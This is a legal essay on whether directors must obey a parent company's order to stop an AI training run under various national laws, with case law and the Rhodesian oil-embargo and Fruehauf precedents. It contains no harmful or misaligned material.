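A parent or executive can also become a de facto director. Section 251(3) does not prevent this because it covers only shadow directors. The leading case is *Smithton v Naggar* (2014). According to vLex's *Holding company directors*, Mr Naggar was a director of a company that owned just over half of a joint venture. He was not on the joint venture's board, but he and one of its managers made important decisions informally, while formal board meetings decided very little. The joint venture lost money on contracts with people connected to him and sued him for breach of duty.

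It lost at trial. According to Walker Morris, another law firm, the judge thought Naggar had been no more involved than one would expect of a major shareholder and client. The Court of Appeal found no reason to overturn the findings, the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2014) reported that day.

Later courts have used the guidance in Lady Justice Arden's judgment in *Smithton*. The main question is whether the person became part of the company's system of governance and took on a director's role. Courts look at what the person did, and an honest belief that they were not acting as a director is no defence. Being consulted or giving approval does not usually make someone a director, because somebody else still makes the decision.

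Arden added that a single act might create liability "in an exceptional case". This makes de facto directorship a greater risk than shadow directorship for a parent that intervenes only once. Suppose a manager in California tells the London engineers to end the run, and the English directors learn of it the next morning. The board would normally decide whether to abandon the company's main project, but here the manager has decided. A court might still excuse one emergency message, particularly if the board could restart the run from saved weights, but the manager could not rely on that.

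*Aston Risk Management Ltd v Jones* (2023) shows how easily repeated involvement in a subsidiary can lead the law to treat a parent's director as a director of the subsidiary too. Mr Jones was a director of a holding company but not of its subsidiary, which produced audiology reports. He argued that a shareholders' agreement gave the holding company oversight of the subsidiary, and that he had only exercised that oversight as a member of the holding company's board.

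The judge found that Jones had run much of the subsidiary himself. He led the discussions with its main customer and took part in day-to-day decisions. His one colleague on the holding company's board went along with almost anything he wanted, so the judge did not accept that a properly functioning board had made the decisions. The same reasoning could apply to a technology founder who dominates the parent's board, even if the minutes record every decision as the parent's.

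### Helping a director to breach a duty

A parent may be liable for what the subsidiary's director does even if nobody at the parent counts as a director. Lord Mance (2015) gave the Privy Council's judgment in *Central Bank of Ecuador and others v Conticorp SA and others*, an appeal from the Bahamas. Privy Council judgments do not normally bind English courts but carry considerable weight.

IAMF, a Bahamian investment fund, had one director, Michael Taylor. He took instructions from the people who controlled Conticorp, an Ecuadorian company at the head of the same group. In 1995 and 1996, on their instructions, the fund transferred its loans and other assets to Conticorp in return for interests in a struggling banking group. Those interests turned out to be worthless. The Privy Council held Conticorp and three of its principal owners liable for US$190.7 million for dishonestly procuring and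 assisting Taylor's breaches of duty.

Mance said that Taylor had breached his duty by following instructions blindly, and that this would have been a breach even if every instruction had been good for the fund. Whether the fund lost money affected only the remedy. Conticorp's owners could not escape liability by saying they had acted only as its officers, and it made no difference whether Bahamian law recognised shadow directors.

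A parent obeying a halt order is usually in a much better position than Conticorp, because it is not taking the subsidiary's assets for itself. It is liable only if it was dishonest, which in *Conticorp* depended on whether the defendants could honestly have believed the transactions were in the fund's interests. The Delaware parent could honestly believe that its English company was better off without a dangerous model or a project the parent could no longer support. If the English company is solvent and its directors are carrying out a special resolution, they are probably committing no breach that the parent could assist.

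The claim would be much stronger if the parent's executives had seen forecasts that stopping would leave creditors unpaid, refused to provide money, and relied on a compliant director not to ask questions.

### If the subsidiary becomes insolvent

The *Insolvency Act 1986* has almost the same definition of a shadow director as the Companies Act, but no exemption for parent companies. A liquidator can therefore pursue a parent for wrongful trading under section 214 after the subsidiary fails, even if the parent was exempt from the general duties under the Companies Act. In *Hydrodam*, Millett said this liability extends to de facto directors too.

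If the parent tells the English board to keep all its staff and wait for Washington to withdraw the order, the subsidiary's debts may grow for months. Once insolvent liquidation or administration is no longer reasonably avoidable, a parent that is a shadow director must take every step it ought to take to minimise creditors' losses, just as the appointed directors must. The parent would be wise either to pay the subsidiary's costs during the pause or to let the board end the pause.

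In 2024, Mr Justice Leech in the High Court found two former directors of BHS, a collapsed British department store chain, liable for wrongful trading. They had carried on after September 2015, when they should have realised that insolvency was unavoidable, and BHS went into administration the following April. Both men were appointed directors, so the case did not extend the law on parents, but it showed that a delay of a few months can cost directors a lot of money.

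The parent also risks being treated as a director if it takes over the subsidiary's finances during a halt. Maitland Chambers' *Re Mea Corporation Ltd* summarises a 2006 case about two men who had controlled how three companies used their income and which trade creditors they paid. The court held that this made the men directors or shadow directors, and that they were unfit to manage a company because they had disregarded the separateness of each company. A head-office finance team that decided which of the English company's suppliers to pay could be compared to them.

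An executive who influenced only one director, rather than a majority of the board, can also be disqualified. Witney describes a power, added in 2015, to disqualify someone who instructed a director if the director's conduct led to the director being disqualified too.

### Claims by outsiders

The parent may also owe a duty of care to people whom the subsidiary's work harms. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), Zambian villagers sued a British parent over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), Nigerian communities sued over oil spills. The UK Supreme Court let both claims proceed against the parents. It held that ordinary negligence law applies and that owning the shares is not enough to create a duty. Much depends on how far the parent took over, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm. Both decisions concerned whether the claims were arguable,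 so neither established that the parent was liable.

For an AI group, the risk depends on what the subsidiary's systems do. Ending an unreleased training run is unlikely to injure anyone. But if the English company also runs a model that helps hospitals monitor patients, and the parent's engineers switch it off without warning, injured patients could argue that the parent took charge of the shutdown and should have arranged a safe handover. Customers who only lost money would have a much harder negligence claim, because English law rarely compensates purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

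The English company's landlord and suppliers might instead sue the parent for inducing breach of contract. Under *OBG v Allan* (2007), the parent is liable only if it knows that the act it is encouraging will break a contract and intends that result. In *Stocznia Gdanska v Latvian Shipping* (2002), the Court of Appeal held a parent liable in tort for its part in a subsidiary's failure to honour shipbuilding contracts. The claim is especially useful to a creditor when the subsidiary has no money left. English law recognises a narrow defence of justification, but no English court has decided whether a foreign AI halt order would satisfy it.

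The landlord has little to complain about if the English company keeps paying rent during a pause, but has a much stronger case against the parent if the parent orders the company to stop paying.

### Choosing how to give the instruction

The parent runs the least risk if it gives the English directors the order and the safety evidence, and they decide for themselves to stop. Following *Conticorp*, Deveney (2016), in *Directors*, advises parents to avoid anything that a subsidiary's board could take for an instruction or an ultimatum. That advice is sensible for everyday group management, but following it may not satisfy a US order that requires the parent to use every power it has.

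If a request is not enough, a special resolution is the safest way to insist, because a parent that passes one is using a shareholder's power and not a director's. Arden started from that division of powers in *Smithton*. The parent's own board should meet to approve the resolution, and whoever signs it should sign expressly on the parent's behalf. Osborne Clarke's *Liability creep in England* (2023) draws similar advice from *Aston*, recommending that the parent act through its whole board and record the capacity in which people made each decision.

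The resolution should leave the English directors to decide what to do about staff, suppliers and contracts. The parent runs little risk of being treated as a director if it cuts off access to its own weights or chips.

Personal messages from executives to London staff carry the most risk, especially if the same executives then manage the shutdown. Because a danger may sometimes be too urgent to wait for a resolution, the English board can give a named manager at the parent advance written authority to pause a run in an emergency. The manager would then be using a power that the English board had delegated, and the board could meet within hours to decide whether to keep the run paused.

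## The same instruction under American, German, Irish and Australasian law

An English board must normally obey a special resolution to stop a training run if its company can pay its debts, but other countries' company law treats the same instruction differently. Suppose the Delaware parent also has wholly owned subsidiaries in Germany, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. On the day of the US order, it writes to each board: "Stop the training run today." No local law forbids them to stop, so how each board must respond depends only on company law.

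### Delaware

In the reverse case, where the UK government orders an English developer to halt and the developer tells its Delaware subsidiary to stop, Delaware law allows the subsidiary's directors to obey. While the subsidiary is solvent, they would struggle to justify refusing.

The leading case is *Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.* (1988). Panhandle, a pipeline group, was about to spin off Anadarko, its oil and gas producer, by distributing Anadarko's shares to its own shareholders. The day before the distribution, three Anadarko directors with senior posts in the Panhandle group outvoted two colleagues to approve contracts that favoured Panhandle. Anadarko said that one contract made it indemnify Panhandle against a possible liability of several billion dollars to Algeria's state oil company. Anadarko's new board rescinded the contracts and sued. The Delaware Supreme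 Court ruled for Panhandle, holding that while Panhandle owned every share, the directors' only duty was to manage Anadarko in the best interests of Panhandle and its shareholders.

Vice Chancellor Leo Strine applied this rule in *Trenwick America Litigation Trust v. Ernst & Young* (2006). After an insurance group collapsed, a trust acting for its main US subsidiary sued the subsidiary's former directors, who had let the subsidiary guarantee or take over hundreds of millions of dollars of the parent's debt. Strine dismissed the claims. He said the directors could follow the parent's instructions unless doing so would violate other people's legal rights, and did not have to repeat the parent's deliberations. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2007 for the reasons he gave.

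A Delaware board can therefore skip the separate discussion of the subsidiary's interests that an English board ought to have. It still needs to check that stopping would not break an obligation to somebody else. A pause should cause no difficulty if the company keeps paying its staff and landlord. Abandoning the lease is riskier, but Strine was mainly concerned with unpaid creditors, so a company that can afford the damages would probably pass his test.

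Delaware stockholders have no equivalent of the English special resolution directing the board. A sole stockholder seldom needs one, because it can usually remove the directors without cause by written consent and can appoint others the same day.

The law is less clear if stopping would make the subsidiary insolvent. Strine thought that its directors might, at most, owe it a duty not to benefit the parent by an action they know will leave the subsidiary unable to meet its legal obligations, but he did not decide whether that duty exists. Directors who had seen a forecast like the one for the English company, with a £90 million shortfall after stopping, would have that knowledge. Pileggi (2011), in *Duties of Directors of Wholly-Owned, Financially Troubled Subsidiaries*, wrote that the Delaware courts had yet to give clear guidance in this area.

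Strine expected creditors to protect themselves through their contracts and fraudulent-transfer law, which can undo a transfer when a company that cannot pay its debts gets too little in return. Neither fits a halt well. Stopping a training run transfers nothing to the parent, although sending the parent the half-trained model for free would be a transfer.

The English parent itself faces little legal risk. In Delaware a parent owes no fiduciary duty to a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cross-border guide to parent company liability for foreign subsidiaries* (2021), US courts generally hold a parent liable for a subsidiary's acts only if the subsidiary was its agent or alter ego, which requires something close to "complete control". The parent's directors face more risk if the subsidiary is already insolvent. Silberglied and Rohrbacher (2011) report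 that the court in the *TOUSA* bankruptcy let a creditors' committee pursue the parent's directors for breach of fiduciary duty on behalf of insolvent subsidiaries.

### Germany

Under German law, the answer depends on the type of company. Most group subsidiaries are GmbHs, or private limited companies, which DLA Piper's *Global Guide to Directors' Duties* (2024) calls by far the most common type. A GmbH's managers must obey the shareholders' instructions. Section 37 of the *GmbHG*, the statute on these companies, requires managers to observe restrictions that shareholders impose by resolution on the managers' power to represent the company. German lawyers read the section more broadly, as a general power to instruct the managers. Legal 500's *Germany Corporate Governance* confirms that the instructions can extend to day-to-day management.

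The formalities are lighter than in England. A simple majority is enough, and a sole shareholder can make the decision first, then promptly write it down and sign it. The shareholders can also dismiss a manager at any time unless the articles require an important reason, although the manager may still have a claim under an employment contract.

The managers must refuse an unlawful instruction. A shareholder cannot, for example, release them from the duty to file for insolvency no later than three weeks after the company becomes unable to pay its debts. Section 43 of the *GmbHG* also makes them personally liable for paying shareholders out of assets needed to preserve the company's share capital. A resolution ordering the payment is no defence to the extent that the creditors need the money.

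The shareholder can also be liable to the company under the Federal Court of Justice's 2007 *Trihotel* judgment if it abusively removes assets needed to pay creditors and so causes or deepens the company's insolvency. The court based this liability on section 826 of the Civil Code, which covers intentional harm contrary to good morals. In practice, an insolvency administrator would bring the claim. The Delaware parent probably would not be liable merely for stopping a training run, because that would not remove any assets from the subsidiary. The risk would be much greater if the parent also took the subsidiary's chips and cash.

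An AG, or stock corporation, is much more independent. Under section 76 of the *Stock Corporation Act* (AktG), the management board runs the company on its own responsibility, so it may consider the parent's request and decline. The parent cannot dismiss the management board directly, because only the supervisory board can do that, and it needs good cause. A vote of no confidence by the shareholders is usually enough.

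Even a board willing to help must consider compensation. Section 311 of the *AktG* prohibits a controlling company from using its influence to make the AG act, or refrain from acting, to the AG's disadvantage unless it compensates the AG. The controlling company must do so within the financial year or, by the end of that year, give the AG a legal right to specified benefits. The management board must also list such measures in an annual report on the AG's dealings with the group and declare whether the AG was compensated.

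This rule protects the company's value as well as its creditors. If an AG lost £210 million by stopping, as the English company did in the earlier example, the parent might have to compensate it for the whole loss, whereas in England £90 million would have been just enough to pay the creditors. But under section 317 the parent owes nothing if a careful manager of an independent company would have made the same decision. Evidence that the model is dangerous would therefore help the parent more than the threat of US penalties, which an independent German company would not face.

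The parent can avoid these limits by making a control agreement with the AG, a contract that places the AG's management under the parent's direction. Under section 308, the parent may then give instructions that harm the AG if they serve the parent or the rest of the group. The management board must comply unless an instruction plainly serves neither. An instruction that spares the parent US penalties would almost certainly serve the parent. If the AG's rules require its supervisory board's consent and the board withholds it, the parent can override the refusal by repeating the instruction, but the parent's own supervisory board, if it has one, must agree.

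In return, the parent must cover the AG's annual losses for as long as the agreement lasts. Its representatives are personally liable if they give instructions carelessly, and they have the burden of proving that they took care. The AG's managers are not liable for obeying an instruction that section 308 required them to follow. Most German commentators think that even a control agreement does not allow the parent to order something that would destroy the AG. The parent also cannot sign a control agreement in response to a halt order and use it immediately, because the agreement takes effect only when it is entered in the commercial register.

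### Ireland

Many US technology companies run their European business through Irish subsidiaries, so a US halt order could easily reach a board in Dublin. Irish law is close to English law. Under section 158 of Ireland's Companies Act 2014, the directors manage the business subject to directions that the shareholders give by special resolution. A solvent Irish subsidiary must therefore obey a special resolution to stop the run. According to *Managing Subsidiaries*, which the Institute of Directors produced with the law firm McCann FitzGerald, directors who receive only an email from the parent may consider the parent's interests but must decide in the interests of their own company.

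*Re 360Atlantic (Ireland) Ltd* (2004) shows the risk for directors who leave everything to head office. The High Court made restriction declarations against directors of an insolvent subsidiary that had allegedly operated as a division of its parent. Such a declaration bars a person for five years from being a director of any company that does not meet minimum capital requirements. According to the Institute of Directors, the court took into account that the board minutes dealt mostly with local regulatory matters rather than running the business. Directors of an Irish AI subsidiary would have a similar problem if they carefully minuted its data protection filings but never discussed its largest training run.

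Ireland's shadow-director rule is much like England's. Section 221(2) exempts a parent company but not its directors, and the Institute of Directors warns that they may become shadow directors if they are heavily involved in managing the subsidiary.

Since 2022, Irish directors have had a statutory duty to consider creditors' interests if they believe, or have reason to believe, that the company is, or is likely to become, unable to pay its debts. They must also consider the need to avoid deliberate or grossly negligent conduct that threatens the viability of the business. A board that cancelled its only project because its parent told it to, without asking how the company would survive, might breach this duty. An Irish court can also order a related company to contribute to the debts of a company in liquidation if its conduct led to the liquidation. A parent whose halt instruction had ruined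 its subsidiary would be an obvious candidate for such an order.

### Australia and New Zealand

Australian and New Zealand law let a wholly owned subsidiary's directors put the parent's interests first, but only if the subsidiary's constitution expressly permits it. Such a provision allows the directors to obey the parent but does not oblige them to. In both countries the board normally manages the company, and a shareholder resolution on a management matter does not bind the board unless the constitution says it does.

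Alcock, of the law firm Mills Oakley, explains that under section 187 of Australia's Corporations Act 2001, a director who acts in good faith in the parent's best interests is treated as having acted in good faith in the subsidiary's interests. This applies only if the subsidiary is solvent and the director's actions do not make it insolvent. In the example with the £90 million shortfall, an Australian director would lose this protection, because stopping would itself cause the insolvency. Alcock adds that directors must still evaluate each decision for themselves.

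A subsidiary without the clause may still be able to stop. In *Pascoe v Lucas* (1999), the South Australian Full Court accepted that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary may take the parent's interests into account, according to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *On side with the full force of law*. A parent that is the sole shareholder can also add the clause to the constitution by signing a special resolution, so it could do this and then ask the board to stop, all on the day of the halt order.

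Replacing an Australian board takes a little more paperwork. According to ACC's *Directors Duties in Australia* (2025), new directors must consent in writing and must have, or have applied for, a director identification number. At least one director of a private company must live in Australia, so the parent cannot fill the board entirely with executives who live in California.

Australian law does not exempt a parent company from being a shadow director of its subsidiary. The parent can also be liable for debts that the subsidiary takes on while insolvent, if it had reason to suspect the insolvency. A parent that tells the subsidiary to keep hiring contractors through a long pause therefore risks having to pay for them.

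Section 131 of New Zealand's *Companies Act 1993* gives a similar permission but does not require the subsidiary to be solvent. If the subsidiary has minority shareholders, they must also agree in advance. Without a suitable clause, the directors must consider the company's interests separately from the group's, as Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2025* (2025) notes, citing *Kumar v Smartpay* (2023). The test is what the director honestly believes, according to Quigley, Goatley and Hickey (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*.

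The Act protects creditors separately. Section 135 prohibits directors from letting the company carry on business in a way likely to create a substantial risk of serious loss to creditors, and section 136 prohibits them from agreeing to an obligation unless they reasonably believe the company can perform it. Directors cannot use their permission to serve the parent as a defence to a breach of either section.

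The directors of Mainzeal, a construction company and wholly owned subsidiary that had relied on informal promises of support from its group, were held liable for breaching these duties. Corporate Law and Governance (2019) reported the High Court's judgment against the directors, who included a former prime minister, Dame Jenny Shipley. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld their liability and set compensation at NZ$39.8 million before interest. A board that agreed to a halt because head office had promised to "look after" the bills could make the same mistake.

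In New Zealand, if a subsidiary's constitution requires the board to follow shareholder directions, section 126 treats any shareholder that takes part in giving a direction as a director for that decision. The parent then owes a director's duties, including those that protect creditors. A binding resolution therefore exposes the parent to liability, whereas in England a formal resolution is the safest way for a parent to insist on its instruction.

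A New Zealand court can also make a parent pay its failed subsidiary's debts under section 271, a power that Mondaq's *Parent company made to pay the debts of its subsidiary* describes as rarely used. In *Steel & Tube Holdings v Lewis Holdings* (2016), Steel & Tube had put a wholly owned subsidiary into liquidation, and the liquidators disclaimed the subsidiary's lease. The landlord asked the court to make the parent pay its damages and won, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *Court of Appeal upholds parent company's liability for debt of subsidiary company* (2016). If a parent halted an AI subsidiary and then liquidated it to escape a long lease of computing capacity, the lessor could make a similar argument.

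### The answers compared

| Legal system | May the parent instruct the board? | What lifts the duty to obey? | Who may be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Not by resolution, but the board must serve the parent, which can usually replace it at once | Violating others' legal rights; possibly causing insolvency | Directors, if they knowingly leave debts unpaid; perhaps the parent's directors if the subsidiary is insolvent |
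| German GmbH | Yes, by simple resolution | Illegality, including breach of the duty to file for insolvency | Managers; a shareholder that strips the company of assets |
| German AG without a control agreement | No | There is no duty to obey | The parent and its representatives, for harm without compensation |
| German AG with a control agreement | Yes, even if the instruction harms the AG | Illegality; an instruction that plainly serves neither parent nor group | The parent, for annual losses; its representatives, for careless instructions |
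| Ireland | Yes, by special resolution | Illegality; creditors' interests if the company is likely to be unable to pay its debts | Directors; executives acting as shadow directors; a parent that caused the liquidation |
| Australia | Only if the constitution makes instructions binding; otherwise the board may choose to obey | Illegality; insolvency | Directors; the parent, as shadow director or for debts taken on during insolvency |
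| New Zealand | Only if the constitution makes instructions binding; otherwise the board may choose to obey | Illegality; a substantial risk of serious loss to creditors | Directors; the parent, as a deemed director or under section 271 |

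## British oil companies and the Rhodesian embargo, 1965 to 1980

Company law often gives a parent some way to stop a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary, as long as no host-state law forbids the subsidiary to stop. When Britain placed an oil embargo on its rebel colony of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the oil companies maintained that South African law forbade their subsidiaries to stop supplying it. Subsidiaries of Shell and BP in southern Africa helped to supply Rhodesia for much of a decade, while their head offices in London said they could not control the trade. A public inquiry, prosecutors and the English courts later examined parts of that claim.

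### Who had to obey the embargo

Rhodesia's government represented white settlers, about 4 per cent of the population. It declared independence on 11 November 1965 without Britain's consent, and Britain banned oil supplies on 17 December. The United Nations Security Council had already called for an oil embargo and made one binding on member states a year later. South Africa, Rhodesia's southern neighbour, refused to apply it.

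The Southern Rhodesia (Petroleum) Order 1965 made it a crime to supply the colony with oil. It bound UK citizens living in the UK, Rhodesian citizens, and companies formed under UK or Rhodesian law, wherever they acted. Britain later extended its sanctions to British nationals living abroad, so a British director in Cape Town could commit an offence. But the rules never covered a South African company merely because a British company owned it. The Lord Chancellor confirmed in a House of Lords debate that the oil companies' South African subsidiaries had been outside British legal control (Hansard, *Southern Rhodesia Act 1965 (Continuation) Order 1978*, 1978).

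Shell and BP themselves had to obey the order, but it did not expressly require them to use their shareholder votes to make their subsidiaries stop. The embargo was therefore like a halt order that covers only the parent's own work. The United States normally applied its sanctions to foreign companies under American control, but it also left them out of its Rhodesian rules. Critics in both countries later asked why parents had no duty to direct their subsidiaries to comply, but neither government changed its rules.

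### What South African law demanded

Shell and BP each owned their South African business through a British holding company. They jointly owned a refinery in Durban and sold much of their fuel together until 1975. The Anti-Apartheid Movement published Bailey's pamphlet *Shell and BP in South Africa* (1978) to press the companies to withdraw, but Bailey accepted that South African law constrained them. The law forbade oil companies to restrict who bought their products or where the products went, so a subsidiary could not lawfully sell petrol to a South African broker on condition that none of it crossed the Rhodesian border.

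According to a government statement in Hansard (1979), many of the companies and their officials risked penalties if they failed to supply oil on demand. The duty to supply would have bound the directors even if every shareholder had voted to stop supplying it. An English board would be in a similar position if a minister directed it to ignore a US halt order.

The American company Mobil sent a vice-president and two other executives to South Africa to investigate reports that its subsidiary was supplying Rhodesia. Bailey recounts that a South African lawyer warned them that investigating could get them prosecuted as foreign agents under the Official Secrets Act. Inside Rhodesia, legislation had turned the oil companies' local subsidiaries into "directed" companies, and London said it had no control over them.

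### The swap with Total

By 1967 much of Rhodesia's oil came through Lourenço Marques, now Maputo, the capital of Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. One of the suppliers there was Shell Mozambique, which was registered in Britain despite its name, so the embargo applied to it. Portugal alleged that British oil companies were involved, and when the British government passed the allegations on to the companies, they denied them.

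George Thomson, the Commonwealth Secretary, met senior executives of Shell and BP in February 1968. At about that time the companies took Shell Mozambique out of the direct line of supply. David Owen, who became Foreign Secretary in 1977, recalled in The Insider, a Zimbabwean publication, that the French company Total supplied Rhodesia, and Shell and BP compensated Total in South Africa. Rhodesia still got its oil, but no British-registered company delivered it.

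Thomson defended the swap in the 1978 Lords debate as "a repugnant necessity". He said it was a contract between two South African companies, which Britain had no legal power to stop. The oil companies had told ministers that South Africa might seize their subsidiaries if they broke their contracts. Accounts differ about when the government learned of the swap. Owen recalled that the companies disclosed it in full in 1968, but Thomson said the first recorded confirmation to ministers came at a meeting in February 1969.

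The swap lapsed in 1971, and Shell Mozambique went back to supplying Rhodesia directly. Owen told the House of Commons that the companies' London offices did not learn of this until 1974 and did not then tell the government (Hansard, 1978).

In 1976, after newly independent Mozambique closed its border with Rhodesia, South Africa's state oil company took over the British subsidiaries' deliveries to Rhodesia. As compensation, the subsidiaries received a larger share of the South African market. A formula based partly on their earlier Rhodesian sales determined the size of the increase.

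### The Bingham inquiry

Much of this became public through an inquiry that Owen set up in 1977 under Thomas Bingham QC and an accountant, S. M. Gray. Their report, published in September 1978, described the swap, its collapse and the compensation deal. It showed that the government had known about the swap. The report found no evidence, however, that ministers knew the swap had lapsed.

Bingham took the South African threat seriously. According to the passage that Thomson read to the Lords, he and Gray did not conclude that the companies had "consciously exaggerated the risks of confrontation" with the South African government. Their report also quoted a BP employee's memorandum recording that Esso had offered in 1970 to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a steep discount. If Shell and BP had withdrawn, a competitor would probably have replaced them. That is a good reason to doubt that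 the embargo could work, but it does not show whether the parents could have made their subsidiaries obey.

In December 1979 the Director of Public Prosecutions decided not to bring criminal charges. The companies had more than 20,000 files, at least 14,000 of them probably relevant, and a case might take four years to reach a jury. Many of the officials most involved were outside British jurisdiction, and some had died. The Director also considered the penalties that local officials had faced for refusing to supply oil. His lawyers warned that a jury might be reluctant to convict people who believed the government had approved of what they did. As a result, no criminal court decided whether South African law gave the London executives a defence.

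### *Lonrho v Shell*: power as a present legal right

The House of Lords considered the parents' control of their subsidiaries in a dispute over documents. Lonrho, a British company, owned the pipeline that had carried crude oil from the Mozambican port of Beira to Rhodesia's only refinery. The pipeline had operated for less than a year when the embargo closed it. Lonrho sued Shell and BP, alleging that they had broken an agreement to use the pipeline and conspired to evade the embargo.

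The procedural rules required each side to disclose relevant documents in its "possession, custody or power". Many of the documents Lonrho wanted belonged to subsidiaries in South Africa and Rhodesia, whose boards refused to release them. According to The In-House Lawyer's *Out of control*, Lonrho argued that the documents were still in the power of the parents, Shell and BP, because they could alter the subsidiaries' articles to give themselves a right to inspect and copy them.

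The Lords rejected this argument in *Lonrho Ltd v Shell Petroleum Co Ltd* (1980). Lord Diplock defined power as "a presently enforceable legal right" to inspect a document without anyone else's consent. Shell and BP had no such right, because they needed the consent of the local boards. They might have been able to acquire one by changing the articles or the directors, but the disclosure rules did not oblige a party to acquire new rights. Lord Diplock left open whether the answer would be different for a company whose sole shareholder and director were the same person.

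The decision interpreted only the word "power" in a rule about evidence. It did not hold that a parent is unable to control its subsidiary, or that local directors may always refuse what the parent asks. But similar wording could matter a great deal in a halt order. Suppose a US order told the Delaware parent to stop all training "within its power". On Diplock's definition, when the order arrived it would not cover the English run, because the decision to stop belonged to the English board. The parent could pass a special resolution that afternoon and gain the right to have the run stopped, but the order would not oblige it to do so. An order that required the parent to do everything it could to stop the training would close this gap.

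A US court might not use Diplock's definition. Some American courts ask whether a parent has the practical ability to get its subsidiary's documents, and a parent that owns all the shares often has it.

English courts have also avoided the effect of the decision when a subsidiary has already agreed to cooperate. A 2022 High Court judgment published by The National Archives sets out the current rules, which refer to "control" and cover documents that a party has a right to possess, inspect or copy. RPC's *Parental controls* describes *Pipia v BGEO* (2020), in which a subsidiary had given its parent standing consent to see its documents. The court held that the consent put the documents within the parent's control.

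The same reasoning could apply if the English board has authorised a manager in California to pause training runs in an emergency. The parent would already have a right to stop the run, at least temporarily, so it could hardly tell a US regulator that the decision belonged to the English board.

Lonrho's claim for damages also failed. In *Lonrho Ltd v Shell Petroleum Co Ltd (No 2)* (1981), the Court of Appeal held that even an agreement to break the embargo would not have given Lonrho a claim for conspiracy, because Shell had not intended to injure Lonrho. The House of Lords agreed, and also held that a company that lost business by obeying the embargo could not sue a competitor for breaching the 1965 order.

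### Telling a barrier from an excuse

Good evidence suggests that the South African legal barrier was real. Local law penalised a refusal to supply, Bingham did not accuse the companies of inventing the danger, and Mobil's own lawyer gave it similar warnings. A director in Durban who stopped supplying Rhodesia's brokers would have taken a personal risk to comply with a law that did not apply to his company.

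But this explains only the sales. By 1976 the state oil company was making the deliveries, so the British subsidiaries no longer had to choose between supplying Rhodesia and breaking South African law. They still took compensation for the lost business, and it is hard to see what law could have required that. Owen objected after reading Bingham's report, and the companies told him that their subsidiaries had ended the arrangement. Thomson acknowledged that South Africa had not openly retaliated, but argued that it had been readier to seize British assets in 1968, when it was under less international pressure. His argument is a fair defence of the original swap, but a much weaker defence of the compensation deal.

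The parents' dealings with their subsidiaries on other matters also suggest that they could influence them. When British law threatened Shell Mozambique, the companies rearranged their supplies within months, with the cooperation of their South African businesses. Bailey reported that BP planned to invest about £250 million in South Africa over five years, with most of the money coming from the parent. BP could have withheld that investment without asking any local director to break the law. An MP pointed out (Hansard, 1977) that one of BP's managing directors also sat on the board of the British company through which it owned the South African business. This gave BP an easy way to ask about the Rhodesian sales, though it does not prove that the director knew about them.

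On the other hand, London apparently failed to notice for three years that the swap had ended. Perhaps the local managers really were independent, or nobody at head office wanted to know. Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid* calls the arrangements "cosmetic" and says that BP's London board tacitly approved them.

Leaked papers from Mobil's Rhodesian subsidiary described a "paper-chase" of sham invoices meant to hide that its South African sister company was supplying it. The papers did not show what head office knew, since a subsidiary can deceive its parent as well as a government, and a US Treasury investigation did not accuse Mobil of knowing about any breach. Shell and BP's silence after 1974 is more damaging, because their London offices knew by then that a British-registered company was back in the trade. If they had been unable to stop it, they would have had strong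 reason to tell the government and ask for help.

The excuse suited the government too. By 1975 the state and the Bank of England together held 68 per cent of BP. The government could appoint two directors with a veto on matters including foreign policy, but had never used it. Successive cabinets had decided that Britain should not risk an economic confrontation with South Africa on its own. Owen told the Commons that Western governments' reluctance to control foreign subsidiaries had let the oil companies "hide behind South African legislation".

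In 1978 Shell and BP undertook to keep their whole groups out of the Rhodesian trade, and to tell the British government immediately if they or a subsidiary had difficulty doing so. A year later, according to Hansard's *Rhodesia oil supplies*, a minister confirmed that these assurances covered the South African subsidiaries. A halt order could impose the same duty to report. If the English subsidiary had difficulty complying, the Delaware parent would have to tell US officials at once what it had asked the English board to do, what the board had answered and which English law prevented compliance, while there was still time for the officials to take the matter up with London.

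## The French court that took over Fruehauf's subsidiary in 1965

Shell and BP said they could not control their South African subsidiaries, but the American trailer maker Fruehauf tried to control its French one. In early 1965, under pressure from the US Treasury, it told Fruehauf-France to cancel an order bound for China. A French court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the order. This is the closest precedent for a foreign subsidiary defying a halt order, but it depended on the company's French shareholders and directors, and a wholly owned AI subsidiary might not have local ones.

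### The order for 60 trailers

Fruehauf owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France and French investors owned the rest, according to *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation* (Corcoran, 1968). Five of the subsidiary's eight directors were American and three were French. Late in 1964, Fruehauf-France agreed to build 60 trailers for the French lorry maker Berliet for about 1.8 million francs (roughly $360,000 at the time). Berliet planned to export them to China, which French law allowed.

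Under the Trading with the Enemy Act, the US Treasury had banned trade with China by any company that Americans "owned or controlled", wherever it was formed. But the Treasury avoided giving orders to foreign companies. Corcoran explains that it instead warned their American shareholders that they would face sanctions if the subsidiary went ahead. In January 1965 it put this pressure on Fruehauf, and the part of the group that ran the foreign businesses told Fruehauf-France to end the contract. A halt order that required the Delaware parent to make its subsidiaries stop would work in much the same way.

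Fruehauf-France asked Berliet to cancel the trailer contract, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue, according to Quimbee's case summary for law students, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of Fruehauf-France's exports, and the damages could have exceeded five million francs, nearly three times the price of the trailers. More than 600 French employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed. Raoul Massardy, its president and general manager, resigned.

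Massardy and the other French directors sued the American directors in the commercial court at Corbeil-Essonnes, near Paris. In February the court appointed an administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the Berliet contract. The American side appealed, arguing that a court had no jurisdiction to interfere in a company's management to impose the minority's view. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment on 22 May 1965, and Berliet received the trailers.

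### Why the company's interest came before the majority's

French directors must serve the *intérêt social*, or company's interest. No statute defines the term (Pereira, 2013, *Fraude et intérêt social*). It could mean the interest of the shareholders, of the company as a separate legal person, or of the whole enterprise, including its workforce. If it meant only the shareholders' interest, the owners of two-thirds of Fruehauf-France would have had a strong case for cancelling the order.

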